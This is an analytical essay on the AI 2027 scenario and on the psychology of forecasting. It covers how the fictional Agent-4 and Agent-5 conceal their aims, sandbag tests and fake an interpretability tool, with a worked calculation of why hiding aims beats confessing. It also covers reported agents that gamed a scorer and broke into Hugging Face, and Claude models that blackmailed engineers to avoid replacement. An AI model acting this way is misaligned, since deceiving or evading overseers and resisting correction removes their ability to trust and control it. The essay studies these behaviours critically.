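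The scenario's idea of power has one openly literary source. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterpart to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases. In the slowdown ending, they give that role to the committee of officials and executives. They include excuses its members might make to themselves, such as that someone worse will seize control of the AIs if they delay. On this view, the danger comes from the position, whether a human or a machine holds it.

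### Which features the technical argument predicts

The case for expecting misaligned AI starts from training. Developers reward a model for output that scores well. If the scoring does not separate honest answers from ones that only look honest, training cannot favour honesty, and it will favour answers that only look honest whenever they score higher. The model may end up with aims that nobody chose.

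Nick Bostrom, whose work is the usual reference on what such a system would do, argues that very different aims can give reasons for the same behaviour. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims for high scores can both achieve more with extra computing power, and neither can pursue its aim once its developers have shut it down or changed that aim. So both have a reason to gain resources and avoid correction.

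The argument holds only if the system has aims that extend beyond its current task, understands that people can alter it, and can plan around them. A system that aims only to finish its current task has little reason to care what happens to it afterwards. Critics can accept every step about resources and still doubt that training produces such long-range aims.

Concealment follows fairly directly if the conditions hold. Suppose a misaligned AI assigns a value of 1 to a future in which it keeps its aims and 0 to one in which developers retrain it. If it admits its aims, they retrain it, so honesty is worth 0. If it hides them and the developers have a 60% chance of finding out, hiding is worth 0.4. Hiding is the better choice at any chance of discovery below 100%. But if the AI expected the developers to give it half of what it wanted in return for confessing, honesty would be worth 0.5, and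 confessing would be the better choice.

*AI 2027* invents the particular deceptions its AIs use. Agent-4 tells people that its research is too complicated for them to understand, which is true of only some of it. It also deliberately does badly at a few unrelated tasks that it expects investigators to use as a baseline, but it guesses the wrong ones. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test and then reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

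Predicting a long-range plan requires stronger assumptions than predicting concealment. The argument gives an AI reasons to keep its options open and gain influence, but it does not establish how the AI would do so, and designing a loyal successor, as Agent-4 does, is only one way.

The sudden betrayal after years of good behaviour is one of the best-supported parts of the race ending, though it looks like the most theatrical. Suppose an attack now would succeed with probability 0.9, and an attack in two years with probability 0.99. Waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than about 9% of the value of winning, since 0.99 × 0.91 is roughly 0.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if an AI hoping to settle space started a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could reach. It could therefore keep looking loyal for much longer than a human conspirator, who will grow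 old.

The killing does not follow in the same way. An indifferent AI has no reason to spare people if doing so hinders its goals, but even slight concern for them might be enough for it to let them live, as Kokotajlo and Lifland accept. Consensus-1 builds around human settlements for about three months before deciding that people are too much of an obstacle. A version that cared about people a little could have kept building around the settlements.

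The discovery of Agent-4's misalignment is the part of *AI 2027* that owes most to the plot. A more capable deceiver should be harder to catch, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4. But the plot depends on someone catching it, since the leaked memo and the vote both follow from that. The discovery does have a technical basis in published tests where adding noise to a model uncovers hidden sabotage. *AI 2027* also avoids the usual confession scene and leaves the committee with evidence that an innocent system might have produced. A later story from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), departs from *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, and departs from it again at the discovery of Agent-4's misalignment.

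Kokotajlo and colleagues made their villain, Agent-5, less persuasive than they believe it would be, because they thought claims of irresistible persuasion would make readers sceptical. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives good advice rather than talking anyone into treason with a few lines of text. They say the plot would still work if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

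### Extinction in two sentences

AI 2027 covers the death of nearly everyone in two sentences of its race ending, in which Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. By comparison, it gives the theft of Agent-2 a box of several paragraphs, with estimates of how fast the stolen files could be transferred out of the building.

This leaves the scenario open to the objection that it gives too little detail about the physical means of extinction, the event that makes the forecast alarming. Killing all of humanity, rather than a large part of it, would require a method that reaches people on remote islands and in bunkers and keeps working when some of it fails. A novelist can leave this method to the reader's imagination, but a forecaster who does so omits a step that could turn out to be very difficult.

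Brevity makes sense here because a careful account of how to kill everyone would be dangerous to publish. The method also matters less in the story than it would today, because by 2030 Consensus-1 runs most of the world's industry and its armed forces, so it would have many ways to win.

That defence depends on the earlier chapters, where the AIs acquire their factories and robots, and which Kokotajlo and colleagues develop in much more detail. In the scenario, new industrial zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the robot economy would double in about a year even without trade. Factories convert to new products about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War. One of their reference points is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces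 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons.

The comparison shows that factories handle material quickly, but not that they can reproduce themselves. A car plant buys its steel, chips and machine tools from thousands of other firms and makes none of the equipment it runs on. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligent management to overcome such limits, though they say they are very uncertain about the speed. Anyone who doubts that management could overcome them also has reason to doubt the extinction, regardless of Consensus-1's goals.

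### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This is the closest thing so far to a real case of many copies acting against people's wishes.

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at the company for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked.

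According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared equipment. Many agents tried to disguise their cheating, largely because they wrongly believed the scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

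The agents fit the five features only in part. They made plans, some of which took days, and they concealed things, though mainly from a piece of software. They had no evident hostility towards anyone, and it is hard to find a betrayal, because they had not been winning anyone's trust while waiting for a better moment. Unlike HAL, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the rest.

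The incident therefore weakens the picture of AI as a villain but lends some support to the technical argument. Training seems to have produced agents that prioritized a high score over what their developers intended, and they broke into another company's computers to get it, causing damage through indifference. Of the six goals Kokotajlo considered for a system like Agent-3, the incident best fits earning reward, which he and his colleagues did not choose for their story.

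In the July incident, nobody saw the agent pursue an aim beyond the test. Agent-4 gives up short-term success to protect a plan that will take months. An agent that tries to pass a test by cheating has not shown that it would do the same, and the incident provides little evidence of whether a more capable successor would.

The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of motive, because a system as skilled as Agent-4 might write innocent reasoning for investigators to read. That possibility is not evidence that the AI is a villain, though, since an observer who treats both guilty and innocent reasoning as signs of a plot is no longer testing the idea. The July agents wrote freely about cheating, which suggests that they were not trying to control how they appeared to human readers.

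The investigation covered only the week from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised boards in training from May. *Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that, unlike others, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes summaries of *2001*, robot novels and now *AI 2027*. If a model imitates what it has read about AI, stories about villainous AI could help to make real systems misaligned. A model that has learned to predict text can imitate many kinds of author, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think this explains why "tropes" from science fiction appear in the behaviour of real systems. In *AI 2027*, however, Agent-4 becomes misaligned in a different way, during later training.

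The best-known real example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which often tried to blackmail engineers who were going to replace it in 2025 tests involving an invented company. Anthropic later attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought science fiction was the most likely source. Some of the company's models had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* cites company figures showing that none has done so in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5.

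When Anthropic trained the model on prompts very similar to the blackmail test, blackmail became much rarer, but the model did no better on a broader assessment it had not been trained for. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports better results from training on documents about the company's written principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably, even though these looked nothing like the tests.

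Fiction can apparently improve a model's behaviour, but this does not show that fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. To find the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text each. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, showing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

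They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with two possible actions, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. In one question, drawn from the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 prepares to build Agent-5, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

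| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI did make these models choose bad actions more often, since removing it lowered the rate in both columns. Extra bad examples had a small effect, which disappeared in situations the documents had not covered. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to those situations.

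Companies train their models further before release, so Tice and colleagues did the same with theirs. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on ordinary text chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, and the one with added good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with added bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to many examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

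The experiment cannot isolate the effect of fiction, because the artificial documents included imitation news reports, lectures and research papers as well as science fiction passages and film plots, and the filter removed factual discussion of AI as well as stories. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing an answer to a short question is very different from carrying out blackmail. Based on these results, a warning such as *AI 2027* might make a model slightly worse, or might even make it easier to correct later. One scenario is also tiny compared with the five billion tokens of bad examples that raised the rate from 45% to 51%.

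The Next Web (2026) suggests a reassuring reading of the blackmail case, in which the model met a situation like those in the stories, continued the familiar pattern and had no real goals. If that is the whole explanation, Anthropic's tests are poor evidence for the argument about resources and correction, because the model was imitating a character rather than working out that blackmail would serve its aims. But a model imitating a villain could still do real harm if it had access to real email. The explanation also does not fit the agents of July 2026, which behaved more like cheating students than like any famous machine from fiction.

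In the jasmi.news interview, Sun asked Kokotajlo whether models that read *AI 2027* might come to believe that AIs take over. He compared a company with that problem to someone who finds raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket. They should remove the raccoons, but they should still not get on the rocket. He would remove *AI 2027* from the training data but still not trust a system whose loyalty depended on not having read it. His scenario includes a similar case, in which OpenBrain deletes every mention of its trick tests from the training data and the AIs guess that the tests exist anyway.

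Kokotajlo's answer is persuasive about a future superintelligence, which nobody should trust if a story could make it misaligned. It is less complete for the models that companies already sell, which people use every day whether or not they meet his standard. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that the text a model is trained on affects how it behaves. Adding examples of AI behaving well is an easy way to improve these models, and it does not require anyone to stop publishing warnings.

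## Does a detailed story make a forecast seem more probable?

Psychologists have found that adding an event to a scenario can make the whole scenario seem more likely, even though each added event makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

### The conjunction rule and the forecasters in Istanbul

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, because every future that contains both events also contains each of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company builds a superhuman programmer by some date and, if it does, a 30% chance that China steals it. The chance of both is 3%. Even if the theft were certain to follow, the chance of both would be only 10%. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone.

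Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for this mistake among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended, both in 1983. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

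The forecasters gave the suspension alone an average probability of 0.14%, and the invasion and suspension together 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in answers to a question about oil and among 245 Canadian students who judged the risk of a flood. The averages in the table are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Estimate |
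|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

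Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely the two are together. A forecaster might think that an invasion of Poland had a 1% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 30% chance of leading to a suspension of diplomatic relations. The chance of both would then be 0.3%, but the forecaster still has the 30% in mind and gives a higher estimate.

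Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. The two averages are inconsistent, however, because anyone who gives 0.47% to an invasion followed by a suspension should give at least 0.47% to a suspension from any cause. This inconsistency does not show which average was wrong. The forecasters who saw only the suspension may have guessed too low because they did not think of an invasion of Poland.

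### Did people misunderstand the question?

The most famous conjunction problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it, apparently because it fits the description better. Marcus mentions Linda in his criticism of *AI 2027*, adding that people love vivid scenarios but are not so good at estimating their probabilities.

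Some psychologists think the students understood probability well enough but read the question differently. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers a choice between "a bank teller" and "a feminist bank teller" seems to mean that the first is not a feminist. "Probable" can also mean plausible. To test the first reading, Tversky and Kahneman asked other students to rate each statement separately, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

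They also ran a version without the word "probability". Students picked a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in a series of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. It is attractive because its share of green is closer to the die's.

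The wording of the question still matters a great deal. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, later ran joint experiments on this effect, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but they still disagreed about how to interpret the results.

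The fallacy is therefore real, but it depends on how the question is presented. Tversky and Kahneman also note that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the 85% is not an estimate of how many readers of a scenario make the same mistake.

One of their less famous experiments is closer to what a scenario writer does. Students ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One group's list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". The other group's list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second group. Adding the motive should lower the probability, since he could have killed an employee for another reason, such as revenge or self-defence.

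*AI 2027* gives motives for most of what Agent-4 does. Such a system is more likely to sabotage research for any reason than to sabotage it specifically to hide its aims, because sabotage could have other causes. But many readers would probably find the version with the motive easier to believe.

### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record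 did not differ. Asking some students in both experiments to explain the imagined event as well had no further effect.

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people imagined or explained a possibility in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that doing so makes people more confident that the possibility is true. They have to assume temporarily that it is true and see how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they pay less attention to the alternatives, look for different information and judge the evidence differently. On his account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

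Kokotajlo writes scenarios this way, treating each period as settled before he starts on the next. If Koehler is right, this method should make its users overconfident in the path they have written. But Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later while the team was working on the scenario, so the effect was not strong enough to outweigh everything else he was learning. His confidence in the order of events may still have grown, but nobody measured it.

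A detailed story may be especially likely to make an event seem more probable when people have no experience of that event. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2023) uses 2020 surveys about Covid to model how people judge unfamiliar risks. In the model, people imagine a new risk by drawing on whatever experiences come to mind, including unrelated ones. Nobody has experienced the arrival of AGI, so people may imagine it partly by drawing on films and scenarios.

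People also seem to give unlikely events more weight when they can easily picture examples. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A scenario gives readers an example of an event they might otherwise struggle to picture.

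### Splitting an outcome into cases

A forecaster can also raise an estimate by listing the ways an outcome could happen. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes. These averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%, 15 points higher than the estimate for natural causes as a whole.

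Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that this effect is less dependable than Tversky and Koehler had thought. Naming typical examples of a category did not raise people's estimates for the whole category, and naming unusual examples lowered them. A scenario with a strange route to disaster could therefore make its readers less worried about disaster in general. Kokotajlo and colleagues had a similar concern when they made Agent-5 less persuasive than they expected such a system to be.

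In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that specialists doing scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan assigned too much probability to too many possibilities as they considered more of them in more detail. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes totaled well over 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, although Tetlock had found them to be better forecasters in general.

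His result complicates one remedy for overconfidence in scenarios. In the jasmi.news interview, Kokotajlo said that a whole tree of scenarios would not give readers an illusion of certainty, and that his team was working on two more branches. The team had also held a contest for other writers, which drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. A fuller tree would remind readers that events could go another way. But if nobody checks that the branches' probabilities add up to 100%, readers may believe that several incompatible futures are all likely.

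### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call a reader's absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall, then measured their absorption with a questionnaire. The more absorbed readers were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also marked fewer passages as sounding false. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made no clear difference.

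If this holds for scenarios, an absorbed reader of *AI 2027* would be less likely to notice a weak step in the plot. Whether the text counts as fiction would also matter less than critics suppose, since readers respond to fiction and nonfiction in much the same way. But Green and Brock's evidence is partly a correlation between absorption and belief, and people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily.

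Narratives change beliefs, but not by very much on average. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined experiments that compared people who had received a narrative with people who had not. The average correlation between receiving a narrative and holding beliefs consistent with it was 0.17. If the two groups are the same size and their beliefs follow a bell curve, the average reader agrees with the story more than nearly two thirds of non-readers do, compared with half if the story had no effect.

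Agreeing with a story's message is also different from judging how probable its events are. Someone might finish *AI 2027* more worried about AI companies without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive. None of these experiments used a text about AI, though some later ones did.

### Marcus's calculation

Marcus tries to show how improbable the scenario is by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it depends on. He supposes there are eight and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers ridiculously generous. "For simplicity" he treats the conditions as independent, so that none makes another more or less likely. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸ = 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 4 in 100 billion.

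The arithmetic would be right for tickets in eight separate lotteries. The events in *AI 2027* are connected, because OpenBrain uses each AI to build the next. If Agent-3 exists, for example, Agent-4 is much more likely than it would be otherwise. For connected events, a forecaster has to multiply conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier events have happened:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₈) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₈ given A₁ to A₇)

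If all eight factors are 80%, the product is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With factors of 90% it is 43%, and with factors of 50% it is 0.4%. The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well, so neither 17% nor Marcus's figure is a forecast.

Connections between events can greatly raise the chance that all of them happen, even if each is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the eight conditions independently has an 80% chance. If it is not, none of them happens. Each condition then has an overall chance of 4%, slightly lower than Marcus assumed. But the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.8%, roughly 200 million times his answer.

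Marcus's calculation also requires every condition to be met on schedule. He writes in the same piece that if one is late, the whole timeline moves back. The scenario could still happen after a delay, and a takeover in 2040 would be no better for its victims than one in 2030.

Even so, Marcus is right to ask for the probabilities. A scenario can describe eight steps that each seem likely without mentioning that, if each has an 80% chance of happening, there is an 83% chance that at least one fails. Marcus complains that Kokotajlo and colleagues did not estimate the probability of each step or of other scenarios. Their supplements contain estimates for the main technical milestones, but a reader cannot combine these into a probability for the whole plot.

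### The multiple-stage fallacy

During the 2016 Republican primaries, Yudkowsky criticised calculations like Marcus's in a Facebook post that the Effective Altruism Forum later reprinted. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed four of them, this method gave him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

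Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for three mistakes he thinks people make when they multiply the probabilities of a forecast's stages. They forget to use conditional probabilities, or underestimate how much their view of the world would have changed if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage, so a sceptic can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

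One surprising nomination does not prove that the method is bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies an "egregious" example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had thought about other routes, and he wanted more evidence before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled its best forecasters using the approach "all the time".

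Breaking a forecast into stages can therefore be useful if the forecaster uses conditional probabilities and allows for more than one route. Marcus's version does neither. Someone defending *AI 2027* could err in the opposite direction by setting the conditional probabilities too high because each step follows naturally in the story.

### One path and the outcomes it illustrates

Even with better arithmetic, the exact story remains extremely unlikely, as Kokotajlo conceded in the jasmi.news interview. This weakens the story less than it may seem to, because the same is true of any detailed account of the future. Suppose a story contains 20 incidental details, such as who wins an election or which month a theft happens, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right. Even if everything else in the story is certain, the chance that all 20 details are right is about one in a million.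 An equally detailed story in which AI progress stalls and life goes on as usual would have the same problem.

The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of every path that leads to it. If there are 2,000 different ways for AI to take over, and each has a 0.01% chance, then the chance of a takeover is 20%, even though any single account of it is almost certainly wrong. The low probability of the path in *AI 2027* is therefore not a reason to dismiss the outcome. One believable path also doesn't show that the outcome is likely, because a reader cannot tell from it how many other paths lead to the same outcome and how many lead to different ones.

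According to *Burdensome Details*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, a forecaster needs enough evidence for every detail they include, but can add together all the possibilities for details they make no claim about. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues name Vance as the winner of the 2028 election. A forecaster who leaves out the name includes every possible winner and loses no probability.

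The race ending requires far fewer events than its plot contains. An AI has to become capable of taking over, its aims have to conflict with human survival, people have to give it enough power, and they have to fail to stop it. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. The plot also includes a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, which the outcome does not require. The story doesn't show which events are essential, so a reader would have to work that out to judge the forecast.

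The question about Poland has the same structure. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Relations between the superpowers worsened sharply, though neither country suspended them. A forecaster in Istanbul who considered only Poland would have left out this possible cause of a suspension.

### Yudkowsky on stories about the future

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, has also warned about the influence of stories for almost two decades. His *Conjunction Fallacy* retells the Istanbul experiment. *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) opens with a line from *The Mikado* that Tversky and Kahneman had also quoted, in which a courtier defends an invented detail as giving "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

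He also cites a 1981 experiment in which 68% of people thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funding to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The cut sounded like something Reagan would do, which made the unlikely half of the statement easier to accept. In a scenario, a familiar detail such as a Senate hearing could likewise help readers accept an unfamiliar one, such as a machine that makes a year of research progress every week.

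In another essay from 2007, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that people who hear about advanced AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. An author made up the events in those films, so they are not evidence. But even someone who rejects the film may start from its picture of the future and adjust it too little. He also pointed out that stories cannot express uncertainty, and illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability.

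A scenario writer has the same difficulty when choosing goals for Agent-4, for example. Yudkowsky later told a story about Sable, but he and Soares offered its plot only as an illustration, which is consistent with his advice, though readers may not treat it that way.

People who write about AI risk have had ample opportunity to learn about the problem from these warnings, but knowing about it gives only partial protection. Tversky and Kahneman found that 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the mistake when ranking eight statements in a version of the Linda problem. When other graduate students with training in statistics rated the statements in a version that made the comparison obvious, 36% made it. Training helped people who could see that they were comparing a combination with one of its parts, but readers of a scenario rarely see the two side by side.

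### Probabilities that were too low

A vivid story can also correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought of the outcome it describes. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge how probable it is.

People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some people saw the full diagram, and others saw one with several major causes removed. To account for the missing causes, the second group should have raised the probability of "all other problems" to about 47%, but they raised it only to about 14%. Anyone who has never pictured how an AI could gain control of a government may similarly underestimate the probability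 of AI takeover.

Fiction has sometimes filled such a gap. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote that the most important failure was one of imagination. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the commission that his worry about terrorists using aircraft as weapons came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings. The novels described a possibility that officials could have checked against what they knew, though the novels were not evidence that an attack was coming.

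A reader who becomes more worried after a scenario may therefore be correcting an estimate that was too low or making a mistake. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 1% chance because they have only considered armed robots. They then read *AI 2027* and learn that an AI might gain power by being useful and trusted. If they give this separate route a 2% chance, their new total should be about 3%. But if their original 1% already included that route, being able to picture it is no reason to raise the estimate. Many people in the British survey by Cave and colleagues already knew the general idea of machines overtaking humans. A scenario would justify a higher estimate for them only if it contained a new route or better evidence for a known one.

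## What do people come to believe after reading about AI risk?

In several experiments and surveys, people read about the dangers of AI and then gave their opinions. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment with *AI 2027*, so any estimate of its effect has to rely on studies of other texts.

A person who gives AI takeover a 5% chance might become more worried after reading a story without changing that estimate. Another reader might correct an estimate that was too low. A story has persuaded readers more than its evidence justifies only if it leaves them worse calibrated. When well-calibrated people give events a 70% chance, about 70% of those events happen.

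To check whether a story makes readers' forecasts more accurate, researchers need to know how events turned out. Suppose a reader gives an event a 30% chance before reading a story and 60% afterwards. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the reader's error falls from 0.49 to 0.16. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.36. A badly calibrated reader can be lucky on one event, so researchers need answers to many questions. The studies of AI texts have mostly measured readers' concern, and sometimes the probabilities they give, without checking the answers against later events.

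### Vivid stories and concern

In an experiment on vividness for her honours thesis, Tabi Ward had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, both versions raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it more.

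The difference was statistically significant but small, with a regression coefficient of 0.06. If that is in points on the rating scale, it is equivalent to one reader in 17 moving up by one point. Readers found the stories about single victims more vivid, which seemed to explain most of the difference. But Ward's team varied the victim, not the vividness, so something else about those stories could have caused the difference. Everyone read a story, so there was no comparison group for the general rise in concern.

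The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. So a scenario can hold readers' attention without describing real events. But *AI 2027* has few individual characters and no named victim, so by Ward's measure it is less vivid than it could be.

Surveys without a comparison group sometimes give much larger figures. *AI x-risk in the news*, which covers surveys about real media items, reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people read an *Economist* piece. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

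In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal kind of vivid story, in which people wrote about their own lives with a language model's help. The stories dealt with two policy problems unrelated to AI risk. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about the writer waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. In the second, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Other participants read an expert's text on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

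The personalised stories made both problems feel closer than the experts' texts did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They also raised policy support compared with the experts' texts, but less consistently, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

The expert's text about satellites was itself a scenario, from a NATO workshop. Subtracting one published comparison from the other suggests that reading it made the problem feel about 0.52 standard deviations closer than writing about something unrelated did, but raised policy support by only about 0.13 standard deviations. A ready-made scenario can apparently make a danger feel much closer without much changing what readers want done about it. This comparison is rough because one group read and the other wrote. Neither experiment shows whether people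 came to think a cyberattack was more likely.

### Human wording and explicit warnings

Marcus objected to the emotional, anthropomorphic language in *AI 2027*. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes readers' opinions. They analysed answers from 815 Americans after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Of these, 718 read a seven- or eight-page packet neutrally explaining either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets described the systems in human terms, saying, for example, that nobody understands "how they think". The other half gave the same information in mechanical terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

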